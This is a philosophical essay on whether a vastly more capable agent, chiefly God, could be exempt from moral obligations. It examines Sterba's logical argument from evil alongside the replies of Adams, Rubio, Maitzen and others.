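# Can a Large Gap in Ability Exempt the More Capable Agent from Moral Obligations?

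## What would it mean for a more capable agent to be exempt?

Healthy adults have moral obligations to other people. Infants and animals have none, and the usual explanation is that they lack some ability that obligations require. A few philosophers of religion have argued that God can also be free of obligations, because he stands so far above everyone else that he owes them nothing. If the size of the difference is what exempts God, we can ask whether any agent could be so much more capable than another that moral obligations no longer apply to it.

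A hungry infant who wakes its parents at night has done nothing wrong, but an adult guest who woke them for fun would have, even if the disturbance were the same. *Against the New Logical Argument from Evil* (Rubio, 2023) uses the infant example and adds a toddler whose parent scolds it for running into the street. The parent scolds the toddler to make it more careful around streets, not because the parent thinks it has done something morally wrong.

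### Rational agents, moral agents and moral patients

A rational agent is anything that sets goals and acts to achieve them. Rubio applies the term to octopuses, dolphins, birds and primates as well as to human infants. A moral agent has moral obligations and can do wrong. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Rubio reserves "moral patient" for beings that have rights but no obligations, but the wider usage is more convenient here because it counts a healthy adult as both a moral agent and a moral patient.

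A hurricane that flattens a village has no goals, owes the villagers nothing, and cannot be wronged. A cat that hunts for sport also breaches no obligation, though a few philosophers do attribute moral agency to animals. But the cat pursues a goal, and a person who tortured it would wrong it. An infant is like the cat in these respects. So a being without obligations can still pursue goals, and others can still have obligations to it. An exempt God would also lack obligations, but would be a rational agent with far greater abilities than an infant or a cat.

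### Exempt, excused and justified

A person who has caused harm can claim a justification, an excuse or an exemption. Sliwa's *The Power of Excuses* illustrates the first two with a pair of cases. In one, a villain threatens to kill a parent's child unless the parent praises the villain's hideous sweater. The parent lies, and the lie is justified, so it needs no excuse. In the other, the police intimidate a witness into giving false testimony, and a court convicts an innocent person. The witness acted wrongly, because the threats were serious but less serious than years in prison. The pressure may still excuse the witness.

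Neither the parent nor the witness is exempt, because we can demand honesty from both and would still demand it the next day. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) contrasts pleas such as "He didn't know" with pleas such as "He's only a child". If I learn that you trod on my hand by accident, I stop resenting you for that injury but still expect goodwill from you. If I learn that a very young child did it, I stop treating the child as someone to resent and think about training the child instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, the now standard terms for these two kinds of plea, "excuse" and "exemption", come from Gary Watson. The entry describes exempt agents as those from whom nobody can reasonably demand better behaviour.

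Writers on responsibility are mostly concerned with blame, and an agent we cannot blame might still have done something wrong. Chevarie-Cossette (2022), in *The Defence-First Approach to Responsibility*, says roughly that a person is exempted when a handicap makes the act less significant. In the debate about God, "exempt" has the stronger meaning that the agent had no obligation in the first place, so there is no wrong to justify, excuse or overlook.

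In each of Strawson's examples, which include young children, people with severe psychological disorders and people who act from compulsion, something is also undeveloped or impaired. *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (Biopolitical Philosophy, 2025) adds animals to the list and criticises the standard reason for exempting these beings, which is that they cannot take part in interpersonal relationships and so cannot contribute to the moral community. It is hard to see a vastly superior agent as belonging on this list. Exempting it requires either finding an ability it lacks despite its superiority or defending the gap view, which holds that the size of the difference is enough by itself.

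### What a gap in ability might show

A large difference in ability might support any of four conclusions:

1. The more capable agent has no obligations at all.
2. It has no obligations to the less capable, though it may have some to its equals.
3. It has obligations to the less capable, but their content differs from the content of ordinary human obligations.
4. It has obligations to the less capable, but their claims count for less when they conflict with the claims of others.

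Arguments about God can move fairly safely from the claim that God has no obligations to creatures to the claim that God is not a moral agent. In Abrahamic theism everything other than God is a creature, so there is almost no one else to whom God could owe anything. Rubio reports that Marilyn McCord Adams denied that God has obligations concerning creatures, because of what she called the "size gap" between God and human beings, and he concludes that if her argument is sound then God is not a moral agent. The inference is much less safe for other agents. A being that owed human beings nothing might still owe honesty to others of its own kind. It would then be a moral agent, capable of having obligations and of breaching them, and its lack of obligations to human beings would need a separate explanation.

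The idea that greater ability changes the content of obligations, by contrast, is familiar. A strong swimmer who sees a child drowning has to do more than a bystander who cannot swim, so in that case the more capable person has the heavier duty. Greater ability may also make a duty lighter, but we cannot tell from the difference in ability alone which effect it will have.

The last conclusion is about how much the less capable count. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the opening chapter of a volume edited by Clarke, Zohny and Savulescu, illustrates it with a runaway trolley that will kill one human being unless someone diverts it onto a track where five sheep are stuck. Most people think diverting the trolley is permissible, and perhaps obligatory. If there were beings with a higher moral status than persons, they might by the same reasoning think they were entitled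 to sacrifice many human beings to save one of their own.

That prospect is alarming, but it would not exempt those beings from morality. The person at the switch still has obligations, and some of them plausibly concern the sheep, since nobody may run over sheep for amusement. The chapter also reports Ingmar Persson's view that superior beings who sacrificed human lives to save their own would be treating human beings only as morality requires. Right or wrong, Persson is assuming that morality applies to the superior beings.

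"Losing moral status" can mean losing obligations or losing protection. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* uses the term for protection: a being has moral status when its interests matter morally for its own sake. The chapter quotes a definition by David DeGrazia, on which moral agents have obligations regarding the being that are based at least partly on its interests. The definition does not require the being to have obligations of its own, so an infant can have moral status without having any. How much protection infants have is disputed. Michael Tooley denied that they are persons, and Jeff McMahan suggested that their status is between that of most animals and that of adults, but on the ordinary view they have full moral status.

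The same distinction applies to humans. If a superior agent had no obligations, humans would still be moral patients and would keep their moral protection against one another. However, the superior agent could not wrong them.

### Why the question arose over God

The argument from evil holds that a good and all-powerful God would not permit the evils we see, so no such God exists. In 1955 J. L. Mackie tried to show that the existence of a good God is inconsistent with any evil. Alvin Plantinga replied that God may not have the power to bring about a world with moral good and no moral evil. Sterba (2023) recounts in *Forty Contributors* that philosophers on both sides widely accepted this reply. Many atheists turned to the more modest claim that evil is evidence against God.

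James Sterba, a moral and political philosopher at Notre Dame, revived the stronger kind of argument in 2019. As Sterba sets it out in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?*, it has five steps:

1. Assume that an all-good, all-powerful God exists.
2. Such a God would necessarily act in accordance with certain requirements to prevent moral evil.
3. If God did so, then necessarily the horrendous consequences of immoral actions would not occur with God's permission.
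4. Such consequences do occur all around us, and if God exists they occur with God's permission.
5. So no all-good, all-powerful God exists.

There are three prevention requirements. Anyone who can easily prevent the horrendous consequences of wrongdoing without violating anyone's rights must do so. No one may allow such consequences in order to provide a benefit that its recipients would morally prefer to do without. No one may allow them either in order to provide a benefit that could come about in countless unobjectionable ways.

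Sterba presents the requirements as a minimal part of the Pauline Principle, the rule that one must not do evil so that good may come of it. Together they are supposed to exclude every greater good for which God might permit horrors. Some goods, such as medical care after a brutal assault or the opportunity to console a rape victim, logically depend on serious wrongdoing. Sterba argues that the assault victim and the would-be consoler would morally prefer that someone had prevented the crime. Other goods, such as freedom from assault, do not depend on wrongdoing, and for these he appeals to God's power. A human rescuer may be able to save five people from robbery and assault only by leaving two others who are farther away, whereas God could save all seven.

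The requirements leave considerable room for human freedom. They apply only at the last stage of a wrong, when the torturer is about to inflict the torture, and God need not interfere with people's thoughts or intentions. Sterba's 2019 version covered "significant and especially horrendous" consequences, but he later dropped the merely significant ones after William Hasker objected that God would otherwise be running a moral kindergarten.

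Rubio grants that the argument is valid, so a theist has to reject one of the premises. The traditional reply rejects the third step by holding that God permits horrors for the sake of some greater good, or to prevent something worse, and so violates no moral requirement. If God is exempt from moral obligations, the second step is false instead, because God can then be all-good without conforming to Sterba's requirements, much as an infant who watches an assault without calling for help violates no duty. Rutledge (2023), in *Divine Morality or Divine Love?*, states that these requirements apply to God only on the assumption that God is a moral agent. Sterba says that the overwhelming majority of traditional theism's defenders accept this assumption. Adams rejects it, and Rubio defends her conclusion partly by comparing infants with slightly older children.

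One of Sterba's several replies to this minority is that his requirements are so undemanding that human beings rarely violate them, and what is easy for us cannot be difficult for God. This would be a good answer to someone who offered an excuse on God's behalf, since difficulty can excuse. But it does not answer the claim that God is exempt, because that claim does not depend on how hard the requirements are to meet.

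Sterba also argues that God's failure to prevent horrors would be morally evil even if God had no obligations. In his view, we can condemn the failure as long as God could have acted otherwise and no sufficient good came of it. Rubio had already compared an earlier version of this reply to condemning a hurricane. That comparison is a little unfair because a hurricane chooses nothing, so a cat that hunts for sport is a better test. The cat presumably could have left a bird alone, and killing it served no greater good, yet hardly anyone would call the cat wicked. Sterba's two conditions seem to be enough only for agents who are already subject to moral requirements, and the two sides disagree about whether God is such an agent.

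Only some of the conclusions that a gap in ability might support would rescue theism from the second step. That step fails if God has no obligations at all, or none to creatures, since the requirements protect creatures. If God's obligations differ in content from ours, the step survives unless the difference removes the duty to prevent horrors. The theist would gain least if the gap only weakened human claims. Sterba's first requirement applies, in his informal wording, when prevention is easy, violates nobody's rights and leaves "no other goods" at stake, so nothing would outweigh even a weak claim.

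## Why did Marilyn McCord Adams think the size gap frees God from obligations?

Marilyn McCord Adams, an Episcopal priest and historian of medieval philosophy, came to the size gap by thinking about the worst things that happen to people. Her book *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1999) is about evils so bad that taking part in them, as victim or perpetrator, gives a person reason to doubt whether their life can be a great good to them on the whole. She thought moral language was too weak for such evils. In *Neglected Values, Shrunken Agents, Happy Endings*, Adams (2002) calls it true but superficial to say that a man who rapes a woman and then cuts off her arms has wronged her. In her view, the older vocabulary of stain, shame and degradation comes closer.

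She concluded that morality is also a poor guide to what is at stake between God and human beings, and she used the size gap to support this. In *Christ and Horrors* (2006), she wrote that "God has no obligations to creatures" and so has no need to justify himself to us. In *Christ and Horrors Part 4* (2007), the psychologist Richard Beck quotes her reason, which is that God is personal but the gap is too big for him to belong to the network of rights and obligations that binds human beings. One of Beck's readers objected that any personal being has ethical obligations to other persons, however inferior. Beck replied that Adams probably did not mean that God has no obligations to humans at all, but her words are hard to read any other way. She repeated the claim in 2013.

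### What is the gap a gap in?

Adams took her view of God from Anselm, the eleventh-century theologian. On this view, God is goodness itself, and every created nature is an imperfect way of resembling God. Natures can be ranked by how closely they resemble God, but even the highest is so far below God that it is almost nothing. Adams treats this ranking as a fact that does not depend on human opinion. She is much less sure about morality, which she calls a useful framework that human societies have developed.

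The size gap is partly a difference in worth. It is also a difference in competence, because God understands and controls what he does far better than any human can, and in dependence, because creatures owe their existence to God, who owes his to nobody. Adams moves between these differences without always saying which one she means, and they support different conclusions.

### Blame for evil, and the duty to leave us alone

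Many theists explain evil by human freedom, saying that people do terrible things and God merely lets them. Two ordinary principles support this explanation. We are usually less responsible for what we allow than for what we do, and when someone else freely steps in and causes harm, the responsibility passes to them. For example, if a landlord leaves matches in a flat and the adult tenant burns the building down, we blame the tenant, but we would blame the landlord if he had left the matches with a two-year-old.

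Adams compares God and humanity to a mother and her infant or toddler, rather than to a parent and a teenager or two adults, as theists often do. She thinks human beings are so much less competent than God that their choices cannot take responsibility for evil away from him. She repeated the point in 2006, in a passage that Beck quotes in *Christ and Horrors Part 2* (2007), saying that human agency lacks the stature to shift responsibility for the way things are from God to us. *Eternal Hell and Impaired Agency* reports her related argument that people who commit horrendous evils can never fully comprehend what they are doing and so are not ultimately responsible for them.

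On the mother-and-infant model, God also lacks a duty that defenders of free will often attribute to him. They hold that God must respect the dignity of human freedom by largely not interfering with people and letting them live with the consequences of their choices, even for eternity. A mother has no such duty to a toddler who is walking towards a road. Adams denies that human agency has enough dignity for God to owe it this kind of respect.

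If Adams is right about both points, God looks more answerable for horrors, because theists can no longer say that evil is our fault or that God had to stand back. The mother in the model is not exempt from obligations. Few people have heavier obligations than the mother of an infant, partly because she is so much more competent than her child. Adams accepts that God is responsible. She says that God set us up for horrors by creating us as personal animals in an environment of real and apparent scarcity. The mother-and-infant model cannot show that God does no wrong in this, so she needs another argument.

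### Responsible to one another, infantile beside God

If human beings are infants, it seems nobody should blame them for anything. Adams avoids this result with what she calls a developmental "double-take", which she found in Julian of Norwich, the medieval English mystic. We can measure a person's agency against God's or against that of other people. Even the most mature adult is an infant compared with God, but by human standards adults have grown from helpless infants into agents whom society rightly holds accountable. By the same human standards, Adams says, Hitler and Stalin were extremely wicked and St Francis and Mother Teresa were morally superlative.

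Similarly, a nursery teacher may think one four-year-old far more considerate than another without thinking of either as an adult's equal. Adams is therefore consistent when she says both that we may blame one another and that our wrongdoing does not relieve God of responsibility for horrors. She thinks adult agency is impaired and doubts that we have the kind of free will incompatible with determinism, but she holds that our ordinary moral practices do not require that kind of free will.

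### The worm

In her 1999 book, Adams argued that, because of the size gap, no human quality or action is in itself a fitting response to God. Her comparison was with a worm, which is no more respectful of human beings when it wiggles to the right than when it wiggles to the left.

It is plausible that a worm cannot insult a human being, but that is a claim about what the lesser being can do to the greater. It does not follow that a human being cannot wrong a worm. The same inference fails for infants, since mothers can wrong them even though they cannot insult their mothers. Exempting God requires a claim about what the greater being owes the lesser, namely that nothing about us places him under an obligation.

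Adams supplied that claim in 2002, after Rogers had objected to the comparison. She explained that she had been endorsing the medieval Franciscan view that no finite good can compel God's will. A human being is more valuable than a worm, and virtue arguably resembles God more than vice does, but both differences are finite. So a human being, by its nature, can no more compel God's will than a worm can. William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century Franciscan, went so far as to say that God would do nothing wrong if he damned those who loved him and gave eternal happiness to those who hated him.

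Her main illustration is that no amount of virtue gives a person a claim to eternal life. Many people who reject her view of obligation could accept that, because an infinite reward seems out of proportion to anything a human being could do. But the argument from evil is about protection from harm, which is a much smaller demand. A drowning stranger has a claim to a rich man's help even though he has no claim to the man's fortune.

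### Why no finite good can compel God

The reasoning behind the Franciscan view comes from John Duns Scotus, who taught a generation before Ockham. Adams (1987), in *Duns Scotus on the Goodness of God*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Things are lovable in proportion to their degree of being. God, the infinite being, is infinitely lovable, and creatures are only finitely lovable.
2. No finite good or collection of finite goods is commensurate with an infinite good, so there could be no good reason for failing to love God above everything else.
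3. Finite goods can conflict with one another, so there can always be a reason against loving any one of them.
4. So right reason obliges every agent to love God above all, and no agent has an unconditional obligation to love any finite good.
5. This applies to God as well, so God is a debtor only to his own goodness.

Scotus's God has obligations to himself, but not to us. He must love himself, and he owes it to himself to be consistent, so he must give creation as a whole a fitting order. Scotus seems to think that God could do this with any collection of creatures he chose. Rubio infers from Adams's position that God is not a moral agent, but this is a little too hasty if applied to Scotus, Adams's medieval source, since his God does have some obligations.

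The weak point is the move from the third step to the conclusion that God owes creatures nothing. If there can always be a reason against loving a finite good, then no obligation to love it is unconditional. But most human obligations are conditional too. I may break a promise to meet you for lunch if my child falls ill, but I still wrong you if I break it because I don't feel like getting up. To show that God owes nothing to a child being tortured, Scotus would need either a reason against helping this child or the much stronger premise that a good which could be outweighed never obliges anyone, even when nothing outweighs it.

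Adams says that a human being is worth more than a worm, so she cannot get the stronger premise by adding God's infinite worth to all the other good there is. That sum would make finite worth count for nothing, because infinity minus any finite amount is still infinity. The total would be infinite whether or not the child suffers, but a human being would also add no more to it than a worm, and God would have no reason to create anyone or to prefer a saint's life to a torturer's.

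The alternative is to give the infinite good priority and use finite goods only to decide between options that are equal in infinite good. Words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, with the second letter mattering only when the first letters match. On this method, God must never sacrifice his own goodness for a creature. But rescuing a child takes nothing away from God's goodness, so the child's finite worth determines which option is better.

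Adams could reply that even if rescuing the child is the better option, God might have a reason to do it without being required to. Mark Murphy has since built an account of God's reasons around this possibility, and it may well be what Adams had in mind when she said that creatures are not "compelling" for God. But the size of the gap does not establish that a creature's good gives God only this kind of reason.

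Scotus's argument also does not exempt a superior agent that is finite. Its fourth step applies to every agent, including humans. On his view, humans have further obligations because they must love God above all and therefore obey his commands, while God has no superior to obey. Angels outrank humans in the medieval order of natures, but they are finite, and Scotus assumes that Lucifer sinned and that God punished him justly. Scotus's argument depends on the gap between finite and infinite, and an agent could be a million times more capable than we are and still be finite.

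### Goodness without obligation

Chandra (2007), in *Ontological and Value Incomensuration*, points out that Adams's view contradicts the assumption of most analytic philosophers of religion that God's goodness is moral goodness. Chandra argues that Adams could have dealt with horrors by drawing on Augustine and Aquinas, without revising traditional teaching about sin and morality so heavily. But Adams does not think God is indifferent. In 2006 she insisted that God "will be good-to each created person" (quoted in Beck, *Christ and Horrors Part 3*, 2007).

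Her standard is whether a person's life is a great good to that person. In her paper on Scotus she had already complained that philosophers who defend God by pointing to a good universe, or to a favourable balance of virtue over vice, leave out his goodness to the individuals who suffer, without which he would not deserve worship. In her view, God meets the standard by defeating the horrors in each person's life, which requires three things. He has to identify with those who take part in horrors, as she believes he did in the crucifixion, so that even their worst experiences become part of their relationship with him. He has to heal them and teach them to find meaning in this. And he has to place them somewhere they are permanently safe from horrors. Since many people die before any of this happens, Adams believes in an afterlife in which God saves everyone.

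Adams compares the result to a friendship between soldiers who met in the trenches of the First World War. They would never have chosen the war as a means to the friendship, but looking back they would not wish away the moments that made them friends.

Adams uses the size gap both to argue that God has no obligations and to explain how he can put things right. If God is incommensurately good, then intimacy with him is incommensurately good for us and can outweigh even the worst that has happened to a person.

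This standard demands more than Sterba's requirements in that God must rescue every person, torturers included, but it demands less when the victim most needs help, because God can meet it afterwards. Gleeson (2015), in *On Letting Go of Theodicy*, argues that Adams's criticisms of those who justify horrors by the greater goods they bring also apply to her own position. He observes that God did not face a hard choice, since creating no world would not have been evil. Thurow (2020), in *Problems with Compensation*, describes what Adams's God offers as a form of compensation. We normally owe compensation to people we have harmed, but for Adams God's offer has to be a gift.

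Adams's assurance that God will give it comes from her belief that God is boundless love, and the size gap does not guarantee it. If a large enough gap did exempt an agent from obligations, it would also exempt one that was equally far above us and did not love us.

### Rogers's objections

Rogers (2002), in *The Abolition of Sin*, replied to the 1999 book from the tradition of Augustine, who traced evil to the free choices of creatures. According to Adams, Rogers thinks the size gap makes human beings too small to bear the image of God. If we are not like God, we have no basis for describing him by analogy with ourselves and cannot meaningfully call him good.

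Adams answers that the image of God in us is our capacity to make sense of our lives, which horrors damage and God can restore. She and Rogers both have to start from human beings in their present condition when describing God, since Augustinians agree that we are now ignorant and weak. Adams also denies that the gap in being comes with an equally large gap in knowledge. But if we know enough about God to call him good by comparing his love to something human, such as a mother's love, then critics may use the same comparison, and a mother who could stop her child's torture and did not would hardly count as loving.

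Most of Rogers's other objections concern sin. She argues that infants cannot sin, so if adults are like infants compared with God, no human is a sinner. Adams's double-take answers this objection because it leaves adults accountable to one another. Adams adds that although some horrors were bound to happen once God put beings like us in a world like this one, no particular horror was inevitable. She never claimed that Hitler could not have refrained from building the crematoria.

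Rogers also objects to Adams's proposal that sin, at its most basic, is a kind of uncleanness that all creatures have simply because they are not God. This uncleanness is nobody's fault, and everyone has it equally. Rogers concludes that, on Adams's view, Hitler and Mother Teresa do not differ in value, "viewed objectively and in relationship to God". Adams replies that "sin" has more than one meaning. All human beings are equally unclean, but they differ in what they have chosen and done, and Mother Teresa had learned to cooperate with God in a way that Hitler had not.

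However, Adams concedes part of the charge. She says that even this difference is not compelling from God's side and does not entitle Mother Teresa to eternal life. She makes a similar concession when Rogers complains that Adams's account of salvation does not distinguish victims from perpetrators. Adams says that horrors ruin both and that God must rescue both by the same general means, though what needs healing differs greatly from person to person.

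Fales (1992), in *Should God Not Have Created Adam?*, accused Adams of lowering human beings in another way. He took her to be proposing that people should obey God's published commandments and leave judgements about what is best overall to God. He wrote that such limited moral responsibility would hardly suit an intelligent dog. The double-take partly answers this objection because it leaves our judgements of one another intact, but it does not restore our ability to judge God, which the argument from evil requires.

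### Dependence, honour and ownership

Adams (2013), in *Ignorance, Instrumentality, Compensation, and the Problem of Evil*, gave two further reasons why God has no obligations to anything else. Maitzen (2017), in *Perfection, Evil, and Morality*, describes them and tests them against the case of Dominick Calhoun, a four-year-old in Michigan whose mother's boyfriend beat and burned him for days until he died. Maitzen argues that a perfect God would have been morally obliged to prevent this.

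Adams first argues that an agent has obligations only to those it needs in order to exist, and that God needs nobody. Maitzen replies that we ordinarily believe something closer to the opposite, that our strongest obligations are to those who depend on us, such as infants, young children and dependent adults.

Adams was probably thinking of Anselm, who held that every creature, including fire, owes it to God to be what God made it to be. God has no maker and so owes no such debt. But human beings also have obligations to strangers who had no part in bringing them into existence, so not every obligation is a debt to one's maker. Dependence also has no fixed connection with size. A brilliant woman may surpass her parents in every ability and still owe her existence to them. On Adams's principle, she would have obligations to her parents but none to her own children.

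Her second reason is that God relates to creatures as a patron relates to clients under an honour code. A patron has no obligation to take on clients or to serve them. But failing to take them on, or neglecting them afterwards, would bring shame on him, because people would conclude that he was less rich and powerful than they had supposed. Maitzen says that, on this view, Dominick's death could threaten only God's reputation, at most.

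Maitzen considers this a huge step backwards. Honour codes treat an injury as done primarily to the victim's patron, and they put the patron's reputation above justice for the victim. In some countries, people who live by such codes consider violent death appropriate for a woman who has been raped. Adams could fairly answer that she never recommended honour codes as a way for people to live. In 2002 she had described honour, purity and morality as partial frameworks, each capturing some values better than the others. But the honour code does not obviously help her even on its own terms. A patron would be disgraced if he let someone torture a client's child to death in his house when he could have stopped it with a word. Adams still has to rely on what God will do for Dominick after death.

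In a talk at Notre Dame in 2013, Adams defended her view with two more remarks. One was Scotus's premise that right reason requires God to love himself above all, because only God is infinitely good. Maitzen replies that we can have obligations to those we do not love above all else. Someone who dislikes the neighbour's dog is still obligated to the dog not to torture it for fun. This reply is hard to answer, because God could love himself most and still owe something to those he loves less.

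Adams's other remark, which she made more hesitantly, was that God owns the universe and may do as he pleases with anyone in it. Maitzen again compares this to owning a dog, which does not entitle anyone to torture it and gives the owner extra duties, such as feeding it. Adams might reply that God's ownership is more complete than ours because he created what he owns from nothing. But parents come closer to creating their children than dog owners do to creating their dogs, and we do not think this gives parents more freedom to treat their children as they please.

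Sterba suggested that the disagreement between Adams and Maitzen should make little practical difference, since both ought to reach the same conclusion about what God should do. Maitzen disagreed in *Reply to Sterba*. On Adams's view, God has no moral obligations. She can say that God, by his nature, will be good to Dominick, and that Dominick will therefore one day have a life he is glad of if she is right, but she cannot say that God would have wronged him by leaving him as he was.

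## How is the infant-and-child case used to extend the argument?

Adams compared human beings to infants and God to their mother, who has heavy obligations to them. Rubio compares God to the infant instead. The infant in his argument is exempt, and he concludes that God is too, although the infant is less capable than we are and God far more so. He wants to show that an agent need not be very different from us to fall outside morality. His argument has six steps:

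1. Some rational agents, such as clever animals and human infants, have no moral obligations.
2. Human children do have moral obligations.
3. The difference between infants and children is minuscule.
4. So a very small difference can be enough to exempt a rational agent from the obligations that bind us.
5. The difference between God and us is vast.
6. So we should expect God to be exempt as well.

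Adams's reasons for exempting God depended on attributes specific to God, such as being infinitely good and owing his existence to nobody. Rubio's argument depends only on the size of the difference, so it could apply to more agents. Unlike Scotus's reasoning, it could exempt a finite superior agent if that agent was different enough from us.

### Agents with goals but no obligations

In Rubio's first step, the example of animals is more open to dispute than that of infants. Nicolas Delon's article *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024) describes a dog in Chile that weaved through highway traffic to drag an unconscious dog to safety. Delon reports that the ethologist Marc Bekoff and the philosopher Jessica Pierce believe many animals are moral agents within their own communities, so that wolves, for example, have a wolf morality. If they are right, wolves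 may have obligations to other wolves and still owe human beings nothing. This would weaken the animal half of Rubio's first step, but he needs only one clear example of a rational agent without obligations, and infants would be enough.

Rubio quotes Augustine's *Confessions* to show how odd it is to judge infants morally. Augustine asks what sins he committed as a baby and suggests that he cried for the breast, resented adults who did not obey him, and tried to hit them when they refused him things that would have hurt him. He says a baby is innocent because its limbs are weak, not because its will is good. He had seen a baby, too young to speak, turn pale with envy and glare at its foster-brother. Rubio comments that viewing infants in moral terms "leads to self-parody".

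Most modern readers probably find the passage a little absurd, which is some evidence that we do not really think babies have obligations. But the passage gives a misleading impression of what Augustine came to believe. In *Of the Merits and Remission of Sins*, he argued that infants could never commit an offence by their own will, and pointed to their weakness of mind and body, their ignorance and their inability to obey a precept. He also called it absurd to say that infants need baptism for sins they have committed themselves, as opposed to sin derived from Adam. The later Augustine therefore agrees with Rubio that infants do no wrong.

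Rubio gives no separate evidence for the third step. He says the difference between infants and children is minuscule and concludes that "it does not take much to stand apart from morality's grasp". Yet he says that human beings uncontroversially count as moral agents only after at least a few years of development. A few years is most of a young child's life, and whether the difference is small depends on how much the child changes in that time.

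### From a minuscule difference to a vast one

In the last step, Rubio argues from the lesser to the greater. He writes that "we should expect" a vast difference to have the same effect as a small one, much as we would say that if arriving five minutes late made someone miss a train, arriving an hour late would have too. The step is not a deduction, since "we should expect" allows that a vast difference might not have that effect.

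An argument of this kind needs a general principle connecting small differences with large ones. Rubio does not state one, but it could take either of two forms:

- **Strong form:** if a difference of a certain size exempts a rational agent, then any larger difference exempts a rational agent too, whatever the difference consists in.
- **Weak form:** if small differences exempt some rational agents, that is a reason to expect a much larger difference to exempt, unless we know something about the case that points the other way.

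The strong form would make the argument deductive. If its other premises were true, God would have to be exempt, and so would any other rational agent that differed from us by more than an infant differs from a child. The weak form only gives us reason to expect that such agents are exempt, and we might have to give up that expectation once we learned why infants are exempt. Rubio's wording commits him only to the weak form.

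Both forms have to cover differences in opposite directions, since an infant is less capable than a child and God is more capable than we are. Rubio anticipates the objection that infants merely lack an ability that God has, and he rejects it, partly with an example about artificial intelligence.

It also matters which beings we compare. An infant differs greatly from a healthy adult and is close only to a slightly older child, but in the last step Rubio compares God with "us". To keep the two comparisons alike, we should measure each agent's distance from the nearest beings that have obligations. This makes no difference to God's case, because even the highest angel would be far below him. But it would matter for a superior agent that had developed by small steps from beings like us, since the nearest being with obligations might be only slightly less capable.

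Rubio also observes that most known kinds of rational agent are not moral agents, a point that does not depend on the size of the gap in ability. This is a reason not to assume that an unfamiliar rational agent has obligations just because it pursues goals. But that is much weaker than a reason to think it has none, so Rubio still needs the step from small differences to large ones.

Sterba claims to have found a contradiction, so he needs it to be necessarily true that a good God would conform to his prevention requirements. Rubio can answer him without proving that God is exempt from them, because a good reason to doubt this premise is also a good reason to doubt the contradiction. Establishing whether a vastly superior agent would in fact be exempt requires a stronger argument.

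### Can we condemn a being that has no obligations?

Sterba replied to Rubio later in 2023, in *Forty Contributors*, but he did not discuss the infant case. He answered a different argument of Rubio's, about God's choice of which world to create. Rubio assumes that there is no best possible world and that any world it would be wrong for God to create is impossible. He argues that if at least one world would be wrong for God to create, then two modest principles of rational choice lead to the absurd result that no world is possible. One of these principles forbids choosing the worst of three or more options. Rubio concludes that no world would be wrong for God to create. Sterba replies that it would be wrong for God to create a world so bad that its inhabitants would have been better off never living. This is very plausible, but Rubio's proof is an argument against it, and Sterba does not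 identify a mistake in the proof.

Sterba's main reply is that God's failure to prevent horrors would be morally evil even if God had no obligations. He made a similar claim in 2019 against Brian Davies, who defends the view, going back to Thomas Aquinas, that God is beyond morality. There Sterba argued that the failure was "still to be condemned" because it would have had worse consequences than the actions of any of the greatest villains. Rubio had this 2019 version in mind when he compared condemning God to condemning a hurricane.

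The comparison counts against the appeal to villains. A hurricane may kill more people than a murderer, yet only the murderer is wicked, so bad consequences alone do not make something wicked. But Sterba also requires that God could have acted otherwise, and a hurricane could not have.

Maitzen describes three men who each fail to save a toddler from drowning in a lake. One cannot swim, another is too oblivious to notice the child's noisy flailing, and the last likes to watch toddlers drown. Maitzen thinks only the last man is truly despicable. The man who cannot swim is rather like the hurricane, because he could not have prevented the death. An infant on the shore would be more like the oblivious man, since it would not understand what was happening. The God of traditional theism could save the child and knows it is drowning, so neither excuse applies to him.

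This does not settle the matter in Sterba's favour, because the man who enjoys watching has obligations like everyone else, and that may be why we are entitled to condemn him. A proper test would require a being that understands and chooses as we do but has no obligations, and no uncontroversial example exists.

Stories about gods may be the closest we can get. In Greek myth, Zeus has Prometheus chained to a rock, where an eagle eats his liver every day. Readers call this cruel without first working out whether Zeus owed Prometheus anything. They would probably still call it cruel if someone convinced them that gods have no duties to Titans, because "cruel" describes what Zeus is willing to do to someone who suffers, and he fully understands what he is doing.

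Some philosophers make a similar separation for animals. Delon discusses Mark Rowlands's view that animals are not responsible for what they do, but can act for moral reasons and have motives that we can evaluate morally. If a dog's concern for an injured companion can be good even though the dog has no obligations, then a being's indifference to suffering might be bad even if that being has no obligations. Delon doubts that Rowlands's position is stable, since a being that really acts for moral reasons begins to look responsible. But Rowlands does not hold animals responsible because they do not sufficiently understand what they are doing or how to evaluate it, and that reason does not apply to God.

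Augustine drew a related distinction in the passage that Rubio quotes. He thought that his behaviour as a baby deserved reproof, but that custom and reason forbade anyone to reprove him because he could not have understood it. God would understand reproof, so this reason for withholding it would not apply to him.

So Rubio's comparison with a hurricane fails, though he may still be right that God violates no obligation. Sterba would do better to drop the word "morally" and say that an all-good being would not stand by while a child is tortured unless it had a sufficient reason. This claim is about what goodness involves, so someone can accept it while denying that God has any duties.

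### What condemnation would add to the argument from evil

Rubio also argues that condemning God would not be enough to repair Sterba's argument. The original argument relied on God's obligations, and without them it needs another premise. He first considers the premise that a good and all-powerful God would do nothing subject to human condemnation. He rejects it because of the Book of Job, in which God allows the devil to ruin Job, a good man, to show that Job's faith is not self-interested. Job protests, and God later says that Job has spoken rightly. Rubio concludes that the God of the Hebrew Bible does not try to avoid human condemnation.

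That is a good answer if "subject to condemnation" means that people will in fact condemn God. Sterba presumably means that they would be right to, which makes Job an awkward example for Rubio. If Job was right to protest and his protest amounted to condemnation, then God did something that deserved condemnation. To avoid that conclusion, Rubio would have to say that Job spoke rightly in bringing his complaint to God even though the complaint was mistaken.

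Sterba had suggested another premise to Rubio in correspondence, that a good God would be good overall in his relationships with others. Rubio accepts this but denies that it requires God to prevent horrors. He imagines a village that depends on its baker for food. When war drives up the price of wheat, the baker raises his prices and the villagers face starvation, although he has contracts for cheap wheat and could have kept bread affordable without losing his profits. He later has a change of heart, sells the villagers good bread at a reasonable price for the rest of his life, and spends his war profits on a school for their children. The baker has violated Sterba's first requirement, but Rubio thinks he has been good to the villagers overall.

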